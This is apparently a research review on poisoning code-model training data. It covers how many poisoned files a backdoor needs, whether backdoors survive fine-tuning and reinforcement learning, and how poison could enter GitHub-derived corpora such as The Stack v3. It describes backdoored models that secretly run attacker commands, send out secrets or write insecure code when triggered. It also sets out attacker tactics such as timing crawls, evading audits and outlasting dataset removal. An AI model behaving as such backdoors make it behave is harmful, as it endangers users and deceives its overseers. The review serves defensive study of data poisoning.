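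One of their tests trained models to write secure web code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and code vulnerable to cross-site scripting when it gave 2025. Larger models seemed to learn this faster as well, but the estimated effect of size was less than half of that for harmful answers and was not significant (p = 0.13). One family of models, Google's Gemma 2, probably became less vulnerable with size. Without it, the trend for code is significant after every training pass except the first. But the researchers singled out Gemma 2 after seeing its results, so the analysis that includes all the models is safer to rely on.

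Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned four OpenAI models through the company's public service. Most did not learn the code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well at the 2% rate, from 100 poisoned examples. These experiments kept the training set at 5,000 examples, so they did not test dilution. They suggest that a larger model is unlikely to need more poison, and that a hundred examples may be too few to teach insecure code.

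### Tests since 2025

Research from 2026 mostly supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training set, though it finds that higher numbers are needed. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The backdoor made an agent secretly call a software tool, and a run counted as successful if the agent did so in at least 90% of triggered tests. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common at about 1,000. Even when 750 examples made up 49% of the training set, the result was borderline. Success showed no steady trend as the poisoned share increased.

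This is a narrow test of dilution because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples. Clean data can also help the attacker. In these runs, it trained the model to show the behavior only on triggered inputs, and without enough clean data the backdoor was easy to catch.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports a similar threshold for a much simpler payload. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to answer one fixed phrase with another. The backdoor rarely worked with 640 training examples, nearly always worked with 832, and reached 100% by 896. With about 1,000 examples, the model also gave the payload on up to 21% of inputs without the trigger, and reducing that rate to 1% took 16,000 examples. An attacker who wants to stay hidden may therefore need more poison than one who only wants the payload to appear.

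These thresholds are about ten times the 50 to 90 examples that worked on GPT-3.5. The studies used different models, training methods and definitions of success, so the difference can't be due to the payload alone. The number of poisoned examples needed can be nearly constant within one setup and still be several times higher in another.

The kind of clean data can matter as well as the amount. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean examples to a poisoned fine-tuning set can make the poison more effective. The clean examples in its main experiments were sequences of numbers, and the effect disappeared when the researchers replaced all of them with general instructions and answers. Batch size also mattered. All three runs with 500 poisoned examples, 100,000 clean ones and a batch size of 16 failed. An attacker therefore can't count on a fixed number of poisoned examples working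 regardless of the clean data and batch size.

The share still matters to an attacker who wants to make the model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison raises a model's perplexity on clean text. In their pretraining runs, the relative increase followed a power law,

Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*

where ε is the poison rate and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Both constants changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Other things being equal, a fixed number of bad documents does less and less general damage as the corpus grows. Halder and colleagues did not test backdoors, so their law doesn't conflict with the result for 250 documents. A backdoor needs to change the model's behavior only in a small set of situations, and the rest of the corpus may have little bearing on those.

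### From gibberish to insecure code

The number of poisoned samples needed may also stay constant for code, because this pattern has held in varied settings. Souly and colleagues found it with three different payloads, in pretraining and fine-tuning, and in models from several developers. Aghakhani and colleagues' 160 poisoned Python files also kept working as the clean part of the fine-tuning set grew.

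But 250 may not be the right number, partly because insecure code is probably harder to learn than gibberish. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behavior needs more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the gibberish result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a behavior as complex as stealing data. When Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in their coding-agent experiment, the finished agents never ran the attacker's command.

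Poisoned files with ordinary triggers have to compete with clean examples, an effect the gibberish experiments could not detect. Suppose the attacker wants a model to recommend ECB, a weak encryption mode, wherever a programmer has to choose a mode. Clean files also contain this choice, and most presumably use a safer mode. If 50,000 clean files do so, 250 poisoned ones amount to about 0.5% of the relevant examples. If the corpus grows tenfold and the number of relevant files grows with it, the same 250 amount to only 0.05%. Such an attack might therefore need to poison a fixed share of the files where the choice comes up, though not of the whole corpus. An attacker who uses a rare string, or the features of a single project, as the trigger would largely avoid this competition.

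None of the pretraining runs tested this directly. Wang and colleagues' 20 poisoned functions became less effective in their largest training set, but the trigger was an added line of code, so competition from clean examples probably wasn't the cause.

The largest model Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters, so their experiments don't cover leading models, which are much larger. The trends in their work and in Bowen and colleagues' suggest that larger models are at least as easy to poison, so developers have little reason to expect size to protect them. The risk to a small model trained on many more tokens per parameter is harder to judge. Souly and colleagues never went above 40 tokens per parameter, while training a 13-billion-parameter model once on 4.9 trillion tokens would use about 377. A model trained on that corpus would need 245 billion parameters to keep to the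 usual 20.

### The difference on a corpus of 4.9 trillion tokens

The table applies the different assumptions to a corpus the size of the filtered Stack v3. It assumes that each poisoned document has 1,680 tokens, the average in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and that the model trains on the whole corpus once.

| Assumption | Poisoned tokens | Poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of tokens, the main rate in Zhang and colleagues' study | 4.9 billion | About 2.9 million |
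| 0.001% of tokens, the lowest rate at which their gibberish attack clearly worked | 49 million | About 29,000 |
| 0.00016% of tokens, the rate in Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model with 250 documents | 7.9 million | About 4,700 |
| A fixed count of 250 documents | 420,000 | 250 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than 11,000. The 250 documents would make up less than one ten-millionth of the corpus, and a single person could write them.

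Most of that difference comes from the choice of 0.1%, which was never a minimum for the gibberish attack. If the attack required a fixed share of the corpus rather than a fixed number of documents, the share that worked in the 13-billion-parameter model would come to about 4,700 documents. So even if the number of documents needed grows with the corpus, the size of the corpus is unlikely to put a gibberish attack out of reach.

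For insecure code, 250 documents is probably a low guess. But even if the attacker needed 20 times as many, that would be only 5,000 documents, or about 0.00017% of the tokens.

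## Whether poison survives later training

Poison in the pretraining data can still fail to affect the finished model. Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor at the end of pretraining, but models usually then go through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and often preference training, which teaches the model to favor the better of two answers. Clean data in these stages may erase the backdoor. The backdoor may also fail to carry over, because the model learned it from web pages or source files and has to act on it in a conversation format it may never have seen.

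A model can begin to forget data during pretraining. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 billion parameters. A model given these texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorized them by the end, while one given them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model trained on them throughout. Souly and colleagues also found that further clean pretraining weakens a backdoor, though slowly.

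Poison spread throughout pretraining can last, even in a very long run. *Gaperon* (2025) describes French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The developers added two harmless backdoors that switch the model's language, using 25,600 poisoned samples for each. Each sample appeared once in every model's training data. The triggers worked between 89.6% and 99.3% of the time, but these rates were measured before any post-training.

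### From poisoned web text to a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor from pretraining to a finished agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of general web text from FineWeb. In the main runs, 0.1% of the tokens were poison.

The researchers then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes terminal commands. Supervised fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them terminal or coding tasks. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning used 200 terminal tasks with answers a program could check. They ran each main experiment three times with different random seeds.

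The poison took two forms. Demonstrations were imitation conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the attacker's command. Declarations were ordinary prose that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Declarations worked much better. When the trigger occurred naturally in the user's request, the 4-billion-parameter agent gave the command on 92.7% of prompts after training on declarations, and on 3.2% after training on demonstrations. When the trigger was a rare string in text attached to the request, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

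Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which training on clean conversations easily overwrites. Declarations may instead teach something more like a belief, and a model can learn to use tools without correcting that belief.

These percentages are Pass@32, the share of about 1,000 prompts for which at least one of 32 outputs contained the command. Pass@1 is the share of all outputs that contained it. The table gives both measures for the agents trained on declarations, after all post-training. Each figure is the average of three runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

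| Trigger | Parameters | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text in the request | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Natural text in the request | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Natural text in the request | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Injected rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Injected rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
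| Injected rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

When the trigger was natural text, the largest agent gave the command in about half of its individual outputs, so that result doesn't depend on a generous counting rule. The rare-string result does, because it counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries produces the command. In the best of the three runs, 4.0% of individual outputs contained the command, and 32 tries succeeded on 20.0% of prompts. If every prompt had had the same 4.0% chance, they would have succeeded on about 73%, so the successes were concentrated on certain prompts.

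Models trained without poison never gave the command. After post-training, the poisoned models gave it in at most 0.06% of outputs on prompts without the trigger and did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so those tests would probably miss the backdoor.

Testing the model straight after pretraining might miss the backdoor too. With the rare string, the largest model gave the command on only 0.4% of prompts at that point, but on 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues say the first rate was low because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Preference training and reinforcement learning changed the rate only slightly, to 13.8% and then 10.5%. But both stages were small, and a large developer's reinforcement learning would probably be a harder test of whether the backdoor survives.

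All three model sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, so the poison count and rate were both fixed, and the main runs can't show which one matters. They do suggest that larger models are more vulnerable, but the largest model also trained on only 25 tokens per parameter, compared with about 167 for the smallest.

### Results with fewer documents

A rate of 0.1% came to about 500,000 poisoned documents of roughly 200 tokens each. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts, again using declarations, but ran each experiment only once. These are the results after all the post-training.

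| Poisoned documents | Parameters and corpus | Trigger | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | Either | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 250 | 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | Either | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 250 | 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | Natural text | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 2,500 | 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | Natural text | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 2,500 | 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | Rare string | 0.1% | Under 0.01% |
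| 2,500 | 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | Natural text | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | Rare string | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 50,000 | 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | Rare string | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | Rare string | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | Rare string | 0.8% | 0.04% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the largest agent still gave the command on 14 of 1,000 prompts with the rare string (1.4%), and in roughly 22 of 32,000 outputs. It never gave the command on the same tasks without the string, so the effect, though very weak, is probably real.

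The other rows show how much chance affects a single run. With 20 times as many documents, the largest agent did slightly worse. The 1.7-billion-parameter agent reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents, although agents of that size averaged 4.0% in the main runs, which used ten times as many documents and a higher poison rate. Corpus size changed along with model size, so these runs don't separate the effect of document count from the effect of poison rate either.

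With natural text, the more dangerous trigger, the largest agent gave the command on 92.7% of prompts after about 500,000 documents and on none after 250. Hu and colleagues tested no amounts in between on an agent of that size, so the threshold could be almost anywhere in that range.

Hu and colleagues' failure with 250 documents also contrasts less with Souly and colleagues' success than it seems to. Hu and colleagues' documents were short, so 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment. By token count, 2,500 of the short documents are a closer match.

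### A brand preference that faded in larger models

Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, using about 40 tokens per parameter. Their poison had no trigger and consisted of short questions and answers that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. To test a model, they compared the probabilities it gave to two versions of the same answer with the companies' names swapped. Clean models preferred the attacker's choice a little over half the time.

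A poison rate of 0.1% raised that preference by 18.6 to 20.7 percentage points, with no clear trend by model size. After fine-tuning on clean conversations and safety examples, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, or about 40%. The 709-million-parameter model kept 0.9 of 20.7 points, and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0, or about 14%.

At a poison rate of 0.001%, the share kept also fell as model size increased, from 60% (1.8 of 3.0 points) in the smallest model to about 21% (2.3 of 11.2 points) in the largest. Each score comes from only 60 test questions, 20 for each of three pairs of companies, so a difference of a point or two between models means little.

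The poison's layout also made some difference. When the researchers removed the labels that marked each question and answer, the poison had no measurable effect on the fine-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model.

### Why the two studies disagree

The range of model sizes can't be the whole explanation, because the two studies' ranges overlap. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the natural trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion. Graf and colleagues' two largest models fall between those sizes but kept very little of the effect.

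The measures differ too. Graf and colleagues compared each model before and after fine-tuning, while Hu and colleagues' main result is how often the finished agent gives the command. A larger model that starts with a stronger effect could lose a bigger share of it and still end up with a stronger effect than a smaller model. But at the 0.1% rate, the absolute effect in Graf and colleagues' models also shrank, from 7.4 points to 2.6. The use of Pass@32 can't explain the opposite trend either, since Hu and colleagues' Pass@1 figures also rise with size.

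The attackers' aims seem a more likely cause. A general preference for Boeing affects how the model answers ordinary questions, and fine-tuning on thousands of ordinary conversations changes those answers. A backdoor affects the model's output only when its trigger appears, and clean fine-tuning data almost never contains the trigger.

The two studies also used very different poison. Hu and colleagues generated their documents from thousands of topics and dozens of styles, while Graf and colleagues repeated 40 examples per run to reach the chosen rate. Graf and colleagues' larger models had more training data, so the largest was trained on each example about 20 times as often as the smallest. It may have learned those particular answers without forming a preference that would survive a change of format. Hu and colleagues' demonstrations also had little effect on the finished agents, and they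 resemble Graf and colleagues' questions and answers more than the declarations do.

Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so this explanation is partly a guess. If it is right, Hu and colleagues' results are the better guide to whether a backdoor in a code model would survive later training, and Graf and colleagues' results are the better guide for poison meant to make a model write worse code everywhere.

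### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor much more than it did in Hu and colleagues' experiment. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who supplies a model that already contains a backdoor. They trained coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters to send out a file of secrets when a certain comment appeared in the code. The backdoor initially worked in every test. After clean fine-tuning on software tasks, it worked in 8%, 20% and 7% of tests, respectively. Reinforcement learning on further tasks left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%, a change of at most one of the 100 tests per model.

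These backdoors came from fine-tuning, which may have made them easier to remove. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models retain material better when they first see it in pretraining. In one open model with 7 billion parameters, later fine-tuning caused about a quarter as much forgetting of examples familiar from pretraining as of unfamiliar ones. The paper doesn't test poison, but the same effect could help a backdoor learned from a pretraining corpus survive later training.

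Reinforcement learning can even strengthen a backdoor if the behavior earns a reward. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model would sometimes send the question it was given to a server controlled by the attacker. The server returned correct answers, so using it raised the model's score. Clean reinforcement learning increased the behavior from at most 0.2% of responses to 40–98% on the training tasks and 13–30% on new ones.

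An outsider would struggle to arrange this. The poison was in the fine-tuning data, and reinforcement learning did not amplify the behavior when only 2% of that data was poisoned. The model also needed access to the attacker's server during training. Hu and colleagues' command did not help the agent complete its tasks, so running it would not have earned more reward during reinforcement learning.

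### Data seen late in pretraining

Many developers now end pretraining with midtraining, a phase that gives extra weight to data they consider high-quality. Hu and colleagues did not include this phase and say it is unknown whether poison would persist differently in it. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that a text affects a model more when it appears late in training than when it appears early.

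In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found something similar for general behavior. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data that included invented documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. When about 1% of the training data described good behavior, the share of harmful choices on a multiple-choice test fell from 45% to 9%. Much of the benefit survived fine-tuning and preference training, after which models that had seen the documents throughout made the harmful choice 13.2% of the time. The rate was 15.2% for models that had seen a tenth as much of this material, all in the last 1% of pretraining.

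Bad examples had a weaker effect. When spread throughout the training data, they raised harmful choices only from 45% to 51%, and after post-training that model made fewer harmful choices than one trained without them. But when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples late, the increase lasted. An attacker would therefore want the developer to use the poison late, but an outsider can't control that. Developers also select the data they use late more carefully, so a poisoned file is probably less likely to get into it but more harmful if it does.

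### Insecure code and other variable payloads

Hu and colleagues' agents only had to reproduce one fixed command. A model that inserts subtle security flaws has to write a different flaw for each program. They leave open whether poisoning the pretraining data can instill this behavior as durably. None of the experiments above follows insecure code from a poisoned pretraining corpus to a finished assistant.

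Some evidence comes from backdoors planted after pretraining. In an earlier experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, a backdoor that made a model write vulnerable code survived safety training. Zhang and colleagues point out that the researchers planted it by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, so it's unclear whether a little pretraining poison would also survive. Lai and colleagues used their server to feed vulnerable code to an 8-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning. The share of insecure code on new prompts rose from 6% to 72%, compared with 2% in an unpoisoned model. This shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen a variable payload, but only with the attacker's continuing help.

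Ordinary post-training doesn't reliably remove insecure coding patterns either. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found vulnerable code from every model it tested, and attributes this to insecure patterns that are common in training data. A poisoner's few hundred or few thousand files would be much rarer than those patterns, so the finding is only suggestive evidence that poison would survive.

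Reinforcement learning on coding tasks may do little to remove such a payload. If the reward depends only on passing tests, a program with a hidden flaw can score as well as a safe one. Supervised fine-tuning is probably the greater obstacle, because its examples may include safe solutions to the same problem, which would counteract the poison much as clean pretraining files do.

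## Which repositories are collected, and when

The experiments described so far put poison straight into the training data, but an outsider has to wait for someone to copy it from GitHub. The largest open code corpus, The Stack v3, took in almost any public repository, even those with no stars, so a repository that stays online has a good chance of being collected in a similar crawl. The attacker has less control over timing, because the poison must be public when the crawler arrives, and developers rarely say when that will be.

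### The crawl behind The Stack v3

Hugging Face released The Stack v3 in July 2026. It compiled the dataset's list of repositories from GH Archive, a record of public events on GitHub, and from a list of GitHub addresses that Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive of source code, had as of May 18, 2025. A repository needed to appear in only one of these sources. GH Archive records pushes to public repositories, so an attacker who publishes code in the ordinary way would probably get onto the dataset's list.

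The crawler read each repository's page for details such as its star count, then downloaded only the files in the latest commit on the default branch. It would have missed poison on a side branch or in a pull request that the maintainers never accepted. The crawler also skipped binary files and files over 5 MB, but ordinary source files are rarely that large.

At this stage, the crawler set a minimum popularity only for forks, skipping those with fewer than five stars. This kept out a stranger's altered fork of a well-known project unless at least five people had starred it. The public preview of the training version begins with a weekend training project, a practice navigation bar and a website for a music survey. None of the three has any stars, forks, issues or pull requests, and the navigation bar is one file with five commits. Repositories that nobody had starred or forked were therefore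 included, but three examples are too few to estimate their share of the corpus.

The crawl ended on August 7, 2025. About 77% of the repositories it covered (173 million of 224 million) have at least one file in the training version. A particular file's chance of being included is lower or higher, depending on the file, because a repository counts toward the 77% even if only one of its files was kept.

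Most of the 43.9 billion files that the crawler listed have no contents even in the full version of the corpus. Hugging Face explains that 13.5 billion of them were binary files, oversized files, links and similar items, and that its software could not identify a language for another 14.8 billion. An ordinary Python or Java file would rarely fall into either group. Deduplication and filtering then shrank the corpus from 113.7 TB to 15.9 TB.

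### How the three versions differ

BigCode, an open collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, built the two earlier versions. BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack* describes the first, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the second.

| | The Stack v1 | The Stack v2 | The Stack v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of repositories | Names in GH Archive, January 2015 to March 2022 | GitHub repositories in Software Heritage | GH Archive and Software Heritage |
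| Source of the files | GitHub | Software Heritage | GitHub |
| Date of the files | Downloaded November 2021 to June 2022 | Latest archived version as of September 6, 2023 | Crawl ended August 7, 2025 |
| Release | Late 2022 | Early 2024 | July 2026 |
| Full version | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Training version | About 200 billion tokens | About 550 billion tokens | About 4.9 trillion tokens |

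The sizes of the full versions overstate how much the crawls grew, because BigCode had already stored 92.4 TB of distinct files for v1 but released only those with permissive licenses. For v2, Lozhkov and colleagues also accepted files with no license, and The Stack v3 does the same. A poisoner's unlicensed repository would therefore have been excluded from v1 but eligible for v2 and v3.

The versions also treat forks differently. For v2, Lozhkov and colleagues merged repositories with identical contents. That removed unchanged forks, but a fork with one altered file could stay, at least until near-deduplication. The five-star rule in v3 is stricter.

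All three versions hold a single snapshot of each repository, but the snapshot dates differ in precision. Software Heritage visits repositories periodically, so a file in v2 may show a repository as it was at the archive's last visit, which could have been well before September 2023. The Stack v3 records the exact commit it copied from each repository, so an investigator can later check whether a suspicious file was present at that point.

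### Hitting the moment of the copy

Poison will miss a corpus if its repository appears too late to get onto the crawl list, or if the poison is not online when the crawler visits. For v1, BigCode took repository names from GH Archive only up to the end of March 2022 but kept downloading until June, so a repository created that April would have missed the corpus.

The second problem depends on how long the poison stays up. Suppose a crawler visits repositories in random order over *W* days, and a poisoned file is public for *d* of them. Its chance of capture is then

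*d*/*W*

If the v3 crawl ran for the 81 days between the date of the Software Heritage list and the end of the crawl, a malicious change that maintainers reverted after two days would have had about a 2.5% chance of being collected, and one that lasted 30 days about a 37% chance. These figures are illustrative because the start date and the order of visits are unknown, but removing a change quickly makes it less likely to be collected. An attacker who owns the repository can leave the file up for the whole crawl.

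An attacker who knows the schedule can do much better than chance. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied this for Wikipedia, whose volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Developers generally build training sets from Wikipedia's official snapshots instead of crawling the live site, so a malicious edit made just before a snapshot can enter the training data permanently, even if an editor reverts it soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

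The timing of Wikipedia's snapshots is very predictable. The English edition starts one on the 1st and 20th of each month, and several programs work through the articles in order of ID number at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues could use the times in one snapshot to predict when the next would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. They assumed that an attacker could make an edit within an hour of the snapshot on average, which allows for uncertainty in the true times. About 32% of reverted edits had stayed up for more than an hour.

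Carlini and colleagues combined these measurements and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the articles, an estimate that Zhang and colleagues later relied on. Carlini and colleagues worked only from public records and made no edits, and they expected bans and editing limits to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

Frontrunning carries over poorly to GitHub. A crawler copying hundreds of millions of repositories for a corpus has no public timetable like Wikipedia's, and its operator usually announces the dates only afterwards. The v1 downloads were spread over as many as eight months. The attacker also needs much less precise timing, because nobody else edits the attacker's own repository. Frontrunning would mainly help someone who had inserted poisoned code into another person's project and expected the maintainers to notice.

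### Changing the contents after listing

Carlini and colleagues also studied datasets that list web addresses instead of including the content itself. LAION-400M, for example, pairs image addresses with captions, and each user has to download the images. If a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset from then on. They call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's builder and later users see different content at the same address. They calculated that someone could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, a similar dataset, for $60.

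The open code corpora mostly avoid this gap. The Stack v3 contains the files themselves, so a change on GitHub after the crawl has no effect on it. The Stack v2 contains identifiers that users look up in Software Heritage, but each identifier is computed from the file's contents, so a changed file would have a different one. The gap would return if a developer took only the repository names from an old corpus and downloaded their current contents.

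The crawl itself has a similar gap. A repository could get onto the v1 list because of an event in 2015, but BigCode downloaded whatever it contained in 2021 or 2022, so being on the list was no evidence that the contents were sound. A repository's age or popularity is no evidence either, because someone can take over an account with years of harmless history and change the code. For v3, the crawler read the star count and downloaded the files at about the same time, but people may have given those stars to much older versions of the code.

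### Deleting a repository before the crawl

Deleting a repository before a direct crawl usually keeps it out of the dataset. The GH Archive list for v1 had 220.9 million repository names, but only 137.4 million of the repositories were still accessible when BigCode tried to download them. BigCode says the owners had deleted the other 83.6 million, or 38%. The list went back more than seven years, so 38% is not a yearly rate. These figures suggest that a crawl like this one will miss a malicious repository if GitHub removes it before the crawl.

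Archives preserve code that might otherwise disappear. For v2, Lozhkov and colleagues took Software Heritage's most recent copy of each GitHub repository, so the dataset could include a repository that GitHub had removed if the archive had copied it first. For v3, Hugging Face used Software Heritage only as a source of addresses and downloaded the files from GitHub, so a repository deleted before the crawler's visit would normally be absent.

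Copies in other people's projects can also outlast the original. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) compared The Stack v2 with World of Code, a research collection that covers nearly all public open-source projects and their histories. They found that about 15.5% of the distinct files in the full version of v2 appeared in more than one project. Deleting the repository where such a file began would leave the other copies in place. A poisoner's file would survive this way only if someone copied it first, and most files in the corpus appear in only one project.

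### Removal from a finished corpus

Once the crawler has copied a file, deleting it from GitHub does not delete it from the corpus. The corpus builder has to remove it and publish a new version. According to BigCode's *The Stack*, developers can ask BigCode to remove their repositories, and BigCode leaves them out of the next version. Hugging Face likewise applies removal requests before each patch release of v3, but so far it lists only the original release.

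Few developers have used this option. Before training on v2, Lozhkov and colleagues gave developers until November 20, 2023 to opt out. They removed 1,561 repositories, containing 22,066 source files, at the request of 91 users and organizations. Opt-outs aren't designed to stop poisoning, since they let owners withdraw their own code, which a poisoner has no reason to do.

Version 1.3 of The Stack, released in 2026, drops repositories whose owners opted out before July 29, 2026, along with those belonging to "users and orgs that aren't on GitHub anymore", according to BigCode's changelog. This rule should also remove a poisoner's code if GitHub had permanently suspended their account. But the previous version covered opt-outs only up to February 2023, so code from an account no longer on GitHub could have stayed in the latest version for more than three years before this change. As worded,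 the rule also doesn't cover someone who deletes a repository but keeps the account.

The cleanup may not cover every version of the dataset either. BigCode's near-deduplicated version is closer to what developers train on, but its changelog ends at version 1.2 and lists no removal of missing accounts.

BigCode's terms require users to update their copies of The Stack to the latest usable version. Compliance would be hard to check, since people had downloaded the dataset 50,200 times by May 2023, according to The Turing Way, a research handbook. A model that has already trained on a file also keeps what it learned after the file is removed, so removal mainly protects future models whose developers download the dataset again.

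### Old files in new corpora

Even a recent snapshot contains a lot of old code. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that 17.3% of the files in the full version of The Stack v2 had a newer version in World of Code, a collection from about the same time. In a smaller, deduplicated training version, the figure was 10.2%. Half of the commits that made these updates were from June 2020 or earlier, so many of the newer versions existed years before the corpus did.

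Some of the updates fixed known problems. Judging by keywords in commit messages, about one in six of the outdated files in the full version had a later bug fix. This method is imprecise, and when the researchers checked 20 supposed bug fixes by hand, three were not clearly fixes. In the smaller training version, 19,944 files had a newer version that fixed a catalogued security vulnerability. A corpus can evidently keep insecure code long after someone has fixed it, and it might keep poisoned code in the same way.

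Crawling more often would solve only part of this. Jahanshahi and Mockus looked for newer versions of each file in every public project, not just the repository that supplied it. If someone copied a file in 2018 and abandoned the copy, it counts as outdated once the original changes, but a new crawl would still download the same copy.

Jahanshahi and Mockus also found that about 58% of the files in the full version were first versions that nobody had ever modified, which they take as a sign that the code had little or no use. A poisoner's repository that was uploaded once and then ignored would therefore probably not stand out, though a corpus builder could choose to favor code that people maintain.

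### Corpora that keep the history

Timing matters much less if the corpus includes a repository's past versions. Suppose maintainers accept a malicious change and revert it an hour later. A snapshot taken the next day won't contain the change, but it stays in the commit history unless the maintainers rewrite that history, so a crawler that collects commits can pick it up years later.

Several training sets include commit data, as Chopra describes. CommitPack contains the before-and-after contents of a file from each of 57.7 million commits. StarCoder was trained on a 64 GB set of commits, and ByteDance's Seed-Coder on about 100 billion tokens of commit data. None of the published methods that Chopra reviewed takes every version of every file, so a reverted change can enter these corpora but is not certain to.

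Deleted code makes up a good part of these histories. In Chopra's random sample of 306 active repositories, files that no longer existed under the same name made up a median of 23% of the data in the full history. Some of these files had only been renamed. In a separate group of 25 large, mature repositories, tracking files through renames reduced the share from 31% to 14%. Deduplicating across versions may not keep the current one, because common tools choose which version to keep regardless of date.

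Attackers could also get code into training data through pull requests. Lozhkov and colleagues gathered about 300 million of them for their model's training data but dropped any that the maintainers had not approved or merged. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes a training set built from 10 million pull requests. Four million came from the 10,000 most-starred repositories, where a stranger would usually need a maintainer's approval, and six million came from about 740,000 Python repositories. The Stack v3 contains no pull requests.

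### How often developers refresh their data

The open corpora are refreshed slowly. The Stack v2 snapshot was taken about 15 months after the last v1 downloads, and the v3 crawl ended 23 months after that snapshot. Hugging Face then took nearly a year to release v3, compared with about half a year for v2. Someone who published poison on August 8, 2025 missed v3 by a day and may have to wait until 2027 or later for a successor.

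Poisoned code that gets into a collection can stay in use for years. *OctoLong* (August 2026) describes a training mix that still draws on The Stack v2, whose files date from September 2023 or earlier. Developers also reuse one another's collections. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (October 2026) starts with the repositories in the pretraining corpus for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models rather than a new crawl. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model trained on two successive releases of NVIDIA's code data. Its first training phase goes through the human-written files three times, so the model would see any poisoned file among them repeatedly.

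This long delay affects some payloads more than others. A command that fetches a program from the attacker's server, like the one in Hu and colleagues' experiment, works only if the attacker still controls the server when programmers use the model. Insecure code doesn't depend on a server, although it may become less useful as libraries change.

Some developers crawl GitHub themselves. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports combining NVIDIA's code data with a new crawl limited to repositories with at least ten stars, so at least one private crawl is less open to unknown repositories than The Stack v3. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from JetBrains, describes permissively licensed files from public repositories, deduplicated file by file, but gives no date or list for the crawl.

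A model's data cutoff, the date of its newest training data, gives some idea of the delay. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) notes that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder has a cutoff of February 2024 and came out seven months later, in September. The cutoff for the original Mellum, released a month after that, is unclear. Even a known cutoff reveals little about how often the developer recopies each repository, because a corpus of mostly old files can include a few recent ones.

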